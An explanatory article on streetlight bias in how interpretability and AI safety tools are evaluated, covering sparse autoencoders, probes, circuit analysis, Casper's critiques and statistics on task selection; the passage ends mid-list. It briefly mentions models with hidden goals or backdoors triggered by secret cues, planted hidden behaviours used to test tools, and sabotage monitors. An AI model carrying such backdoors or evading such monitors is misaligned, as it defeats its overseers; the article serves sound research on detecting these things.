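# Fixing Evaluation Tasks in Advance: Streetlight Bias in Tests of Interpretability and Safety Tools

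## What is streetlight bias, and which safety tools does it affect?

Streetlight bias is the distortion that results when researchers judge a method on tasks they chose because they already knew the method does well on them. The term comes up mostly in interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings. Many interpretability researchers offer their tools as a way to make AI systems safer, so it matters whether a tool that does well in a paper would also work on a problem its makers did not choose.

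Suppose two teams want to show they can change what a language model says by altering its internals. The first team searches through millions of the model's internal features and finds one that responds to mentions of a famous bridge. When the team turns that feature up, the model mentions the bridge in every answer. (The AI company Anthropic did something similar with the Golden Gate Bridge in 2024.) The second team gets a list of a hundred changes from someone who has never seen the features, such as making the model say that an athlete plays a different sport or that a company has its headquarters in another city. This team must attempt all hundred and report how many worked.

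The bridge demonstration proves that the tool can make at least one change, but it gives almost no information about how many others it can make. The searching team would find the same bridge and publish the same demonstration whether the tool could make one in a hundred of the changes people want or ninety-nine. Testing the tool on the list would distinguish these cases, since the number of successes would be near one in the first and near ninety-nine in the second. That count holds only for changes like those on the list, so a tool that can change where a model places a company's headquarters may still be useless against deception.

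### Where the term comes from

A drunk man loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight. When a policeman asks why he is searching there, the man says that the light is better.

The philosopher Abraham Kaplan used the story as a warning about scientific method in 1964. Some of the first interpretability researchers to use it applied it to their own work. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives a drink to somebody, where the right answer is Mary. In a companion post, *Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object Identification*, they called this kind of work "streetlight interpretability". They had picked the task largely because it was crisp and algorithmic, and they warned that it was "probably unrepresentative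 of how easy it is to do interpretability in general".

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher at MIT, used the term to criticize the field. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, cite his 2023 writing for the term and apply it to work that examines AI systems only under ideal conditions. A commenter on *EIS XIII: Reflections on Anthropic's SAE Research Circa May 2024* (Casper, 2024) pointed to Anthropic's steering demonstrations as practical results. Casper replied that they were under a streetlight, and that a better experiment would start with "a predetermined set of edits" and then use the tool to make them.

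These cases differ in degree. Wang and colleagues chose a task they expected to be easy, but they could still have failed at it. The team that studied the bridge feature chose its task after finding the feature, so it had little chance of failing.

### The tools

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which each layer rewrites in turn. Most interpretability tools read or alter these activations. Some tools give researchers more freedom than others to choose an evaluation task late instead of fixing it in advance.

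A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Its encoder gives each feature *i* a strength *fᵢ(x)*, which is zero or positive. Its decoder then rebuilds the activations *x* as a sum, *x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x)·dᵢ*, where *dᵢ* is feature *i*'s fixed direction and *b* is a constant. Training penalises both the gap between *x* and *x̂* and the total strength of the features, and the second penalty pushes most of them to zero. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with up to about 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at once, and the rebuilt activations captured at least 65% of the variance in the originals. A change that somebody else asks for may depend on the remaining variance,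 up to 35%, which the dictionary missed. Researchers learn what the features are only by inspecting them after training, so the features they find suggest tasks on which the SAE will look good.

Steering means changing a model's output by adding a direction to its activations, or otherwise altering them, while it runs. The direction can come from an SAE feature, or from the difference between the model's activations on contrasting examples, such as flattering and frank answers. A researcher has to name the behaviour before choosing examples, but can browse an SAE's features without having one in mind.

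A probe is a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, that researchers train to predict a property from a model's activations, such as a word's part of speech or whether the model is being deceptive. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it. Training needs labelled examples, so here too researchers must choose the property first, but they can still try many properties, datasets and layers and publish the ones that worked.

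Circuit analysis treats the model as a graph of connected components and looks for the subgraph responsible for one behaviour. For the sentences about Mary and John, Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text), which they sorted into seven classes. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that most current methods of this kind explain how a model produces one particular token, roughly one word. This favours short, clearly defined tasks even before researchers deliberately choose what to test.

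Model editing makes a targeted change to what a model says about one fact or does in one kind of case, usually by altering its weights, the numbers set during training. It is probably the least exposed of these tools to streetlight bias, because its researchers already have public lists of edits to run. Explaining how a model works does not guarantee that such edits will succeed. Barez and colleagues note that researchers can identify a mechanism and confirm that it causes a behaviour, yet still be unable to control that behaviour reliably.

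Streetlight bias can also affect tools outside interpretability. For example, it affects a monitor that watches AI agents for sabotage if the developers test the monitor only on attacks they thought of themselves.

### What a researcher can choose after seeing the results

A baseline is the rival method that a new tool must beat, often a simple one such as prompting (asking the model) or fine-tuning (training it further on examples). A benchmark is a shared set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) sketches one for steering and editing, with a main metric, datasets and a check for side effects in each of its three settings. A downstream task is one whose goal can be stated without mentioning interpretability, such as "stop the model from writing insecure code" rather than "find the feature for insecure code."

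Preregistration means recording hypotheses, tasks, methods and analysis before the results are known. In a registered report, a journal also reviews the plan and accepts the paper before the experiments run. Both practices rely on the distinction between exploratory work, which generates a hypothesis, and confirmatory work, which tests one that was fixed beforehand. The search that found the bridge was good exploratory work, but readers go wrong when they treat it as confirmatory.

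Researchers can make four separate choices after they have seen results: the example, the task, the metric and the baseline.

The choice of example is the most visible of these choices. Templeton and colleagues say that they selected the features they examine first, including the Golden Gate Bridge feature, because they have straightforward interpretations, and that these features do not represent the whole dictionary. They also analyse features drawn at random, which corrects for a biased choice of examples but not for a biased choice of task. Readers can learn from a random sample how easy the dictionary's features are to interpret, but they would need a different test to learn whether it contains what someone else needs.

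Researchers have a good deal of freedom in choosing metrics because the field has not agreed on any. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, lists the lack of accepted measures among the field's main problems, alongside "cherry-picked" achievements. The circuit for Mary and John shows how much the choice of metric can affect a result. A reviewer objected that the paper used the mean difference between the model's scores for the two names instead of the mean absolute difference. If a circuit overshoots the full model by two points on half of the sentences and undershoots by two on the other half, its mean error is zero but its mean absolute error is two. One defender of the plain mean replied that an explanation of good performance can ignore noise, but granted that an explanation of failures cannot.

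Wang and colleagues also rightly changed a measurement partway through. To switch off a component, they replaced its output with an average. They first averaged over sentences that all contained a repeated name, so the average still carried the information that a name was repeated, and switching off the components that detect repetition seemed to have little effect. They later averaged over sentences that did not involve the task. Changes made after seeing results can be improvements, which is a reason to disclose them rather than forbid them.

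It is easy to leave a strong baseline out of an evaluation. Casper criticized the 2024 demonstrations for this, separately from streetlight bias, because nobody had compared the SAE edits with fine-tuning or other ways of changing a model. He admitted that a fair comparison would be awkward, because an SAE needs a great deal of computing before the first edit and much less afterwards. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, argues in *Principles for Picking Practical Interpretability Projects* that ordinary machine learning will probably work best for controlling a model with the help of example data. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team recommends starting with the simplest methods and designing new ones only once those have failed.

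The discussion below focuses mainly on the choice of task, partly because a bad choice is hard to see from outside. Cherry-picking means reporting favourable examples, tasks, metrics or baselines and leaving out the others, so an honest log of every experiment would expose it. Such a log may not expose streetlight bias, because a team can report everything it ran, with a sound metric and a strong baseline, and still mislead its readers if it never ran the tasks on which the tool would have failed. Christopher Potts of Stanford, who defends interpretability in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, shares this concern with the field's critics and urges his colleagues to analyse problems that matter, not only toy problems that show off a method.

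### Casper's five tiers of rigour

Casper has sorted interpretability work that aims at safety into five tiers:

1. Pontification. Researchers declare that they have interpreted a model, on the strength of a definition or of hypotheses they merely assert.
2. Basic science. They use an interpretation to make a prediction, usually a simple one, and the prediction holds.
3. Streetlight or toy demos. They accomplish a useful type of task, but in a version that is toy, cherry-picked or under a streetlight.
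4. Useful engineering. They accomplish a useful task, and show convincingly that the tool does it better than other machine-learning techniques.
5. Net safety benefit. They show that the tool is competitive and also that it reduces risk more than it speeds up AI capabilities.

The team with the bridge belongs in tier 3, where Casper put Anthropic's version. The team with the list does not reach tier 4 just by accepting the list. If its tool makes eighty of the hundred changes and fine-tuning makes ninety-five for less money, the team has fairly measured an uncompetitive tool. Tier 5 would require a list of dangerous behaviours instead. When Casper drew up the scale in 2024, he thought that one study had barely entered tier 4 and that none had reached tier 5. The tier 4 study extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to expert players.

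The scale is one critic's judgment, and its third tier groups faults that don't always occur together, since a small task can still be a fair test. Casper's examples include a study that removed a known gender bias from a small model without labels that distinguished the bias from the intended signal. He called the task a toy but praised the study for resembling real debugging, where people may not know in advance what they are looking for.

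### Why safety tools have more to lose

The user of a safety tool is often looking for something that nobody has identified, such as a hidden goal or a backdoor that makes the model misbehave on a secret cue. That user may not know what to test for, unlike an engineer who wants a chatbot to talk about bridges and can test it on bridges. Barez and colleagues call unknown failure modes a core concern in safety work. They therefore suggest that methods that discover a model's concepts may work better than methods that need the concepts named beforehand.

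Demonstrations favour behaviours that are easy to find and recognise, whereas the failures that reach the public are those that developers did not find or recognise with the methods they had. A tool's performance in demonstrations is therefore poor evidence of how well it would catch those failures, and it dangerously overstates the tool's reliability. Bereska and Gavves ask researchers to study worst-case performance for a similar reason, adding that current techniques often fail even on models that have not been trained to resist them.

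*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (2025) argues that SAEs may be weak at acting on concepts people already know but powerful at finding ones they don't. The writer of a list of edits already knows every concept on it, so an SAE could fail the whole list and still be useful. This is a fair objection to using one list to test everything, but evaluators can still fix discovery tasks in advance. For example, an outsider can plant a hidden behaviour in a model and see whether people using the tool find it. Without such a target, any feature that turned up, such as one for a bridge, would count as a discovery.

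## How much can choosing the task afterwards inflate a result?

If a tool's developers test it on twenty tasks and report only the best result, the tool can appear to give a large improvement even if it gives none on average. Part of the apparent gain is luck, which tends to disappear when somebody repeats the experiment on fresh examples. The rest is a real advantage on the chosen task, which remains when the experiment is repeated but is only weak evidence of how the tool performs on other tasks.

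### Luck alone

Suppose a tool is no better than its baseline on any task, and researchers compare the two using a statistical test that gives the tool a false win 5% of the time. The chance of no false wins on *k* independent tasks is 0.95^k, so the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^k, which is 40% for ten tasks and 64% for twenty. Researchers who publish only the winning task can report a "significant" result without writing anything false.

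Selection also exaggerates the size of a win. The highest of several noisy scores is usually too high because luck helped put it on top, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) demonstrated it in *The Leaderboard Illusion* using Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks language models by asking users to choose between anonymous answers. They submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them in the ranking, so a developer who could keep the better score would have gained 17 points without improving the model. Some developers had many more scores to choose from. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants that Meta tested before it released Llama 4. These developers were choosing among models, but choosing among tasks inflates a result in the same way.

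As a rule of thumb, the best of *k* equally good candidates will look better than it is by about σ√(2 ln *k*), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. *Bag of Tricks or Bag of Myths?* (2026), a paper on automated suicide risk assessment, applies this to eight candidate changes with a σ of 0.007 and gets an inflation of 0.014, which it treats as an upper bound. If the noise is independent and normally distributed, the expected inflation is about 0.010.

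Researchers can remove this kind of inflation by rescoring the winner on examples that weren't used to choose it. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) recommends this for systems that repeatedly revise their own instructions and keep the best version. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 fresh items would take only a tenth of the resources used by the search. With so few items, however, the measurement error would be as large as a typical gain, and measuring gains of a few points would take a few hundred items.

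### When the tool really is better at some tasks

Fresh examples do not solve the whole problem, because most tools really are better at some tasks than at others. A fuller model divides the gain that researchers observe on task *j* into three parts:

*observed gain_j = μ + δ_j + ε_j*

Here *μ* is the tool's average gain over its baseline across all the tasks readers care about. The second part, *δ_j*, is how far the tool's gain on this task is above or below that average. The third, *ε_j*, is noise, which changes whenever researchers rerun the task on fresh examples.

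Suppose a tool has a *μ* of zero, so that it does harm as often as good. Suppose also that *δ* and *ε* are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 6 and 3 percentage points. Their variances add, so observed gains have a standard deviation of √(36 + 9), or about 6.7 points. The highest of twenty draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. Authors who try twenty tasks and report the best will therefore report, on average, a gain of about 12.5 points.

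Differences between tasks account for 36/45, or 80%, of the variance and, on average, for the same share of the gain on the winning task. About 10 of the 12.5 points are therefore a real advantage on that task, and the other 2.5 are luck. A second team should expect a gain of 10 points if it reruns the winning task with fresh examples, but no gain if it draws a new task at random.

| Tasks tried | Expected gain reported for the best | Expected gain on rerunning that task | Expected gain on a new random task |
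|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 7.8 | 6.2 | 0 |
| 10 | 10.3 | 8.3 | 0 |
| 20 | 12.5 | 10.0 | 0 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 13.5 | 0 |

Replication on the same task removes the inflation caused by noise but not the inflation caused by selecting the task. The second team would recover four-fifths of the published gain and would probably call the replication a success. More careful measurement by the first team would not help either. If they could measure every task perfectly, they would always find the tool's best task and report a gain of 11.2 points. All of that gain would replicate on the same task, but a new task would still show no gain.

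Choosing the task afterwards can also hide harm. If the tool made results 5 points worse on average, the best of twenty tasks would still show a gain of about 7.5 points, and a rerun of that task would show a gain of about 5.

The 10 points are useful to anyone who has exactly that task, but it is a mistake to expect them on other tasks. For the same reason, we would learn little from repeating the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration, because few people doubted that the feature would make the model talk about the bridge again.

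Dau, Bagnall and colleagues (2018) built a deliberately silly example from real data in *The UCR Time Series Archive*. They maintain a public collection of datasets for classifying time series, such as heartbeats. A standard baseline gives each new series the label of the most similar series in the training data. They invented an "FQT distance" that drops the first quarter of every series before making the comparison. They wrote it up as if for a paper, with results on 20 datasets. It beat the baseline on all 20 and cut the error rate on one of them by 6.8 percentage points.

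At the time of the experiment, the archive held 85 datasets. The truncated version cut the error rate by at least one point on 19 of them and did not on the other 66. On one dataset, it raised the error rate by 23 points. Every number in the mock paper was true, and anyone who repeated the 20 experiments would get exactly the same results, because the method involves no randomness and the archive fixes which examples are for training and which are for testing.

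### What a random sample of tasks would show

The researchers in the worked example could have drawn their twenty tasks at random and reported the average result instead of the best one. The average over *n* random tasks is an unbiased estimate of *μ*, with a standard error of √((σ_δ² + σ_ε²)/*n*), where σ_δ and σ_ε are the standard deviations of the task-specific part and the noise. For twenty tasks the standard error is 1.5 points, so the reported average would usually fall within 3 points of the true value, zero. This would require no extra experiments, only a change in what is reported.

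The formula also implies that if a team with a limited budget wants to know how well its tool works in general, it should usually add tasks before repeating measurements on the same tasks. Repeating measurements reduces only the noise. Five tasks measured perfectly would give a standard error of 2.7 points, compared with 1.5 points for twenty tasks measured once each.

The tool in the example helps on half of all tasks, and by more than 6 points on about one in six. An average doesn't show this variation, so researchers should publish the individual results along with it. They also need to say which tasks they sampled from, since the average holds only for tasks of that kind.

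Choosing tasks at random removes the bias but does not guarantee an accurate result. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) tested whether a subset of a benchmark's tasks would rank AI agents in the same order as the full benchmark, using rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Random subsets did fairly well on average, but on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, the correlation fell to −0.19 in the worst case.

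### Related tasks and uncounted searches

The calculations so far assume that the tasks are independent. Suppose instead that all twenty are requests to move a company's headquarters, and that this similarity accounts for half of the variance in the tool's gains, so any two tasks have a correlation of 0.5. The best task then stands out less, and its expected gain falls from 12.5 points to 8.9, because the formula is now multiplied by √(1 − 0.5). The chance of a false win from luck alone also falls, from 64% when the tasks are independent towards 5% as they become copies of one another.

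Correlation between tasks is a bigger problem for authors who report the average of all twenty. It raises the standard error from 1.5 points to 4.9, so the twenty tasks carry about as much information as two independent ones. Authors who ignored the correlation would understate their uncertainty by a factor of about three. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing language models, reports a similar error when researchers treat several sampled answers to the same question as independent. The correct standard error can then be more than three times the one they publish. Because related tasks tend to give similar results, authors can also pick the family of tasks after seeing which one suits the tool.

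If authors disclose how many tasks they tried, readers can partly allow for it. The usual method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tasks, *k*, so the best result among twenty tasks must be significant at 0.25% instead of 5%. This protects against luck but hardly at all against selection. In the example, the useless tool would still pass easily, because its gain of 12.5 points is more than four times the standard deviation of the noise.

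Usually nobody knows *k*. A researcher might look through a tool's outputs, spend a minute on an idea, drop it and remember only the ideas that seemed promising. Going from ten attempts to a hundred raises the expected gain in the table from 10.3 points to 16.8. Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) point out in *X-Hacking* that choices made in response to the data can distort results whether or not the analyst means to mislead anyone, though their experiments concern analysts who choose a model because they like the explanation it yields. Even researchers who run a single task can benefit from selection if years of earlier work have taught them where the tool does well.

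Researchers may also underestimate how much their own searching inflates a result. *Selection bias in the reported performances of AD classification pipelines* describes a contest to diagnose dementia by computer in which entrants estimated their own accuracy before the organisers tested them on unseen cases. All 29 overestimated it, by almost 20 percentage points on average. However, they chose among methods of analysis rather than tasks, and they may have been less careful than usual because they knew an independent test was coming.

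### How many methods can look best

Choosing the task afterwards inflates a result more when a method's performance varies more from task to task. Researchers in several branches of machine learning have measured this inflation by taking results on a full set of tasks and calculating what an author could have reported by choosing among them.

Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, tested 13 forecasting methods, from simple statistical formulas to large neural networks, on varied benchmark datasets. For each method, they looked for the subsets of datasets on which it ranked highest. An author who chose four datasets, the number they say most studies report, could make 46% of the methods look like the best of the 13 and put 77% in the top three. With three datasets, the figures were 54% and 92%.

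Selecting datasets could make even unreliable methods look best. Two of the neural networks, Informer and TCN, ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the dataset, yet an author could present Informer as the winner by choosing up to five datasets, and TCN by choosing up to six. Using six datasets instead of three cut the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40%, but an author choosing six could still place 77% of the methods in the top three.

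A shared benchmark limits this freedom, but somebody still has to decide which tasks go into it. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) studied the scores of 55 models on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks. Only six of the 55 models came first on any of the 70 possible subsets of four tasks. Lower places were much less stable, and the subsets gave almost 60 different versions of the top three.

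Dehghani and colleagues found similar instability in other benchmarks. On a benchmark of 19 image tasks, they ranked 32 models by each task and compared each ranking with the one based on the overall score. The rank correlation averaged only about 0.6 and was negative for some tasks. On Long Range Arena, which tests models on long inputs, the model with the best overall score did not come first on any of the five tasks they list. An author who wanted a different winner could therefore pick one of those tasks, without running any new experiments.

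The effect of choosing the task combines with the effects of choosing the metric and the analysis. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed a comparison of 13 methods for predicting how long cancer patients survive, based on 18 datasets. It combined nine selections of datasets, two performance measures, four ways to fill in missing results and four ways to combine scores, giving 288 defensible versions of the same study. Eight of the methods came first in at least one version, and four others ranked second at best. The remaining method, which ignores everything known about the individual patient, ranked as high as third.

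Few honest researchers would try all 288 versions, so Nießl and colleagues also simulated a researcher who starts from the original design, changes one choice at a time and keeps whatever helps a favoured method. Eight of the 13 methods reached their best possible rank this way, and 11 needed no more than two changes. The performance measure and the selection of datasets made the most difference. A reader of the finished study could not check when the researchers made these choices.

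These three studies measure how much authors could inflate a result, not whether any did. *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (Ebiele, Bendechache and Brennan, 2026) comes closer to measuring what authors actually do. It covers 28 papers on methods for deciding which variables a model should use, most of which introduced a new method, and records the share of datasets on which the new method beat every rival in the paper. Papers from before 2010 used 3.4 datasets on average and reported wins on 100% of them. Papers from 2020 onwards used 11 and reported wins on 68.5%. This pattern would appear if authors with few datasets had picked favourable ones. But the later papers also compared against more rivals (7.7 on average, up from 2.6), which makes it harder to beat them all, so the fall does not by itself show selection.

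A more direct test is to evaluate a published method under conditions that its authors did not choose. *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods* (2022) did this for four methods by moving each to a new study design, and three performed worse. Four methods are too few to estimate how common the problem is, and a new design changes more than the task. Still, the experiment can detect any advantage the authors gained by choosing the task, which an exact replication would miss because it reuses that task.

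## What evidence is there that interpretability papers chose their tasks this way?

Most of the evidence comes from critics who read interpretability papers closely, and Stephen Casper made the most detailed case. In a series of posts in 2023, he complained that researchers kept explaining how networks do simple things, such as detecting curves in images or doing arithmetic in a one-layer model. None of these tasks seemed especially important for AI safety, and by his account the papers did not explain the choice of task. He concluded that some of the results could have been p-hacked. P-hacking usually means trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result, so here it would mean trying different tasks until one gives a neat explanation.

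Casper also objected that people could guess the solutions to these tasks in advance. The curve circuit, for instance, finds edges and then combines them into curves, as almost anyone would expect. People use neural networks for problems whose solutions they cannot write down, so he thought we learn little about the failures that matter for safety from success on guessable tasks.

### The sentences about Mary and John

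Casper's most specific example is indirect object identification, the task that Wang and colleagues studied in GPT-2 small. They generated sentences like the one about Mary and John from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. According to Wang and colleagues, three steps are enough to do the task:

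1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that appears more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

The main parts of the circuit match these steps. One group of attention heads detects the repeated name, a second steers attention away from it, and a third copies the remaining name.

Casper replied with a counterexample in which Alice reminds Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and that Charlie wants roller skates, so Bob gives roller skates to somebody. The right answer is Charlie, but Bob and Charlie both appear twice, so the three steps would discard them and output Alice. Casper ran the sentence through GPT-2 small, and the model correctly answered Charlie.

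A single sentence is enough to show that the three steps do not describe everything the model can do, though not to measure how often the model succeeds outside the templates. "Indirect object identification" is therefore too broad a name for what Wang and colleagues explained, although the sentence does not strictly contradict their paper, because they defined the task by their own templates. One of the paper's peer reviewers also objected to the definition.

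Wang and colleagues had tested the limits of their own explanation by adding a middle sentence that repeated Mary's name, so that both names appeared twice and the three steps left no name to output. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the middle sentence repeated John's name instead, the error rate was 0.4%. The explanation had correctly predicted which change would cause more errors. But the model still gave the right name the higher probability in more than three-quarters of the sentences that repeated Mary's name, for which the three steps give no answer, so it was probably also using another method. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that they did not fully understand these cases.

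The explanation is also less complete within the templates than the 99.3% suggests. The post *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* describes testing GPT-2 small on all 9 million sentences that one family of the templates can produce with the original names and objects. The model failed for a noticeable share of the names, including Lisa, and an average over random sentences hides these failures.

The paper has one sentence about why its authors chose the task, which says that the task is linguistically meaningful and has an interpretable algorithm. Casper was therefore not quite right that it gave no details about the choice. The companion post said more and admitted that the task was probably unrepresentative. Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where most of the team worked, also asked the public for more tasks of this kind in *Help out Redwood Research’s interpretability team by finding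 heuristics*. The ideal task had to occur in the model's training text and follow a simple rule that GPT-2 small already used, preferably one that somebody could write as a short computer program.

The team said that it favoured easy tasks. This is enough to establish a mild form of streetlight bias, but not p-hacking, which would require the team to have tried other tasks and dropped them when the results were poor.

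The choice mattered more as other researchers adopted the task. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which describes a toolkit for finding circuits, calls it the most-replicated task in the field and uses it to check six circuit-finding algorithms. Using it makes sense because researchers know this circuit head by head and can see whether an algorithm finds the right parts. But passing this test shows only that an algorithm can recover a circuit of this kind.

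Other standard tasks are similar. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), on how to evaluate interpretability research, lists nine earlier results for replication. Besides Mary and John, the tasks include completing acronyms, checking whether brackets balance, and predicting a year later than one already mentioned. A person could state the rule for most of them in a sentence. Completing acronyms was also one of the two tasks that best met Redwood's criteria in 2022. The list also includes open-ended questions, such as how a model detects sarcasm, for which nobody has a rule.

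### Feature visualisation

Casper made a different criticism of feature visualisation, a way to picture what a neuron in an image classifier responds to. A program usually starts with random noise and adjusts the pixels until the neuron responds as strongly as possible. Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, published an influential article on the technique with colleagues in 2017. The images on its cover are clear enough to describe at a glance.

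Casper asked readers to compare them with random images from OpenAI Microscope, a public collection of visualisations from several networks. He showed a batch from a deep layer of the Inception-v4 network. These were much murkier, and Casper, who often works with such images, said they were typical.

This comparison is suggestive but informal. The 2017 images came from a different network, Casper showed only one layer, and he judged clarity by eye. A fairer test would draw neurons at random from the original network and ask people who don't know the study's purpose to describe the images. Casper also accepted that a paper may put its best examples first to help readers understand, and admitted to doing so himself. But he objected when a paper built its argument on a series of chosen examples without a rigorous test.

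One of Casper's cases was a neuron that Olah and colleagues interpreted as responding to cats, foxes and car bonnets. They supported this reading with photographs that activated the neuron strongly. Casper, who thought the bonnets looked more like pool tables, asked why researchers should not simply use the photographs. He cited a 2020 experiment by Borowski and colleagues in which people predicted neurons' responses better from natural images than from synthesised ones.

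A commenter on Casper's post defended the technique. The 2017 article includes neurons that respond to similar photographs, where the synthesised images appear to show which part of the photograph each neuron responds to. You can't tell from a photograph of a dog whether a neuron responds to the snout or the fur. Casper agreed that the images were useful alongside photographs, but he still wanted the technique tested on a task.

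In 2020, Olah and colleagues connected neurons into circuits, including one for detecting curves. A network contains an enormous number of possible circuits, and Casper criticized them for presenting a chosen few without correcting for how many they could have examined. But Casper thought that an in-depth study of the curve detectors by Cammarata and colleagues left little room for doubt about how the detectors worked, which suggests that findings about a cherry-picked example can still be correct.

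### Four papers from one conference

To avoid cherry-picking the worst papers in the field, Casper looked at all four papers accepted at NeurIPS 2021 with "interpretability" in their titles. NeurIPS is the largest AI conference, and 2021 was the latest year for which he could get a full list.

Casper judged interpretability papers by whether anyone could use the results. Suppose a researcher thinks a neuron detects dogs because its visualisation looks like a dog. Casper would call that a hypothesis. If the neuron responds more to photographs of dogs than to others, the evidence is better but still weak. He would be satisfied if removing the neuron left the network unable to recognise dogs but otherwise unharmed, because the researcher would then have used the interpretation to control the network. He would also accept an interpretation that predicted how a network handles unfamiliar inputs,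 or that let someone replace the network with something simpler.

By this standard, he thought that all four papers fell short:

| Subject of the paper | How its authors evaluated it | Casper's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Which training examples most influence an image-generating model | A sanity check, a look at similar images, and a test at spotting unusual inputs | No baselines, and only a slight effect on unusual inputs |
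| A formal language for asking questions about models | The time needed to answer questions about decision trees | No demonstration that the language is useful |
| Speeding up image models by skipping redundant parts of the picture | Example images that show which parts the model keeps | The authors call their images "obviously" better, which Casper did not find obvious |
| Training models to produce cleaner maps of the pixels they rely on | Scores for how well the maps cover the important pixels | No practical use, and no comparable rival method |

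Casper said the papers were not necessarily bad. The second was theoretical work not meant to introduce a tool, and he liked the speed-up in the third.

Four papers are weak evidence about a whole field. If half of all interpretability papers met Casper's standard, a random sample of four would contain none that did about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). The four were also not a random sample, since many papers on interpretability do not use the word in their titles. Casper cited a database of 5,199 works on the subject. He was the only judge, and he had set the standard himself.

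The exercise does not test for streetlight bias directly. Casper asked whether the authors had evaluated their work on something useful, which they could have failed to do even if they had fixed every task in advance. He found that at least some papers at a leading conference had weak evaluations, which would have left their authors plenty of room to choose favourable tasks, but this does not show that any of them did so.

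### What the surveys concluded

Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Transparent AI*, reviewed more than 300 works on the insides of neural networks and concluded that cherry-picking is "harmful and pervasive". They observed that many papers showcase a single, highly successful use of a method, often in a toy model, and they cited a dozen works in which methods did well on only a fraction of examples.

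They worried that readers may overestimate a method, and that researchers may put their effort into methods that can explain only simple things. For example, a method that looks for concepts in single neurons is less general than one that looks for them in combinations of neurons. If everyone reports only the concepts that happen to be represented by single neurons, the less general method can appear just as good.

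Räuker and colleagues recommended that researchers test their methods on tasks drawn at random or picked by an adversary. Researchers studying circuits, for instance, should try to explain randomly chosen neurons as well as the ones that were easy to interpret, and should say plainly if their method works only in some cases.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reached similar conclusions. It says that evaluations on tasks that weren't cherry-picked are still relatively uncommon, and that interpretability tools have not been consistently useful in them. Its paragraph on "streetlight interpretability" cites the work on Mary and John, and says that researchers deliberately chose such tasks to be simple, which gave a misleading impression of how hard it would be to find the circuit for an arbitrary task. Attempts to find circuits for arbitrary tasks have gone less well.

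These verdicts are credible because they come from people who know the literature, but "pervasive" and "relatively uncommon" are expert impressions. Neither survey counted how many papers had cherry-picked their tasks. Casper co-wrote both surveys, so they are not independent of his posts. But the 2025 survey's many authors also include Arthur Conmy, who worked on the Mary and John circuit, and Neel Nanda, who studied the arithmetic model, and its criticism covers their own work.

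Barez and colleagues noted in November 2026 that improvements reported in different papers are often hard to compare, because researchers judge SAEs by one set of measures and circuit-finding methods by another.

### Networks that have learned nothing

Stronger evidence comes from experiments that don't depend on anyone's opinion of a task. Researchers can run an interpretability method on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. If the results still look good, similar results on a trained network are not evidence that the method found something the network learned.

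In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that matter most to a classifier's decision. They replaced the classifier's trained weights with random ones, and some of the maps still looked plausible. A researcher who judged those maps by eye would have accepted them as explanations of the trained classifier, even though its trained weights were gone.

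*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects similar failures for several other methods. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The neuroscientists had deliberately left out the correction for testing many small regions of the brain at once.

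Méloux and colleagues did the equivalent with BERT, an older language model. They gave it random weights, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged its activations over each sentence. Several patterns in the activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe could predict this better than chance. This can happen because a random network still turns different words into different activations, so a probe can learn which activations go with words like "terrible" even though the network is untrained.

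They then proposed a test for telling such results from real ones. A researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to *B* random versions of it, and counts how many random versions score at least as well as the trained one. The p-value is

*p = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as well) / (B + 1)*

They tried it on three probing tasks, with 20 random versions each time:

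- **Film reviews.** Probes on every layer of the trained BERT clearly beat guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the probes on random versions.
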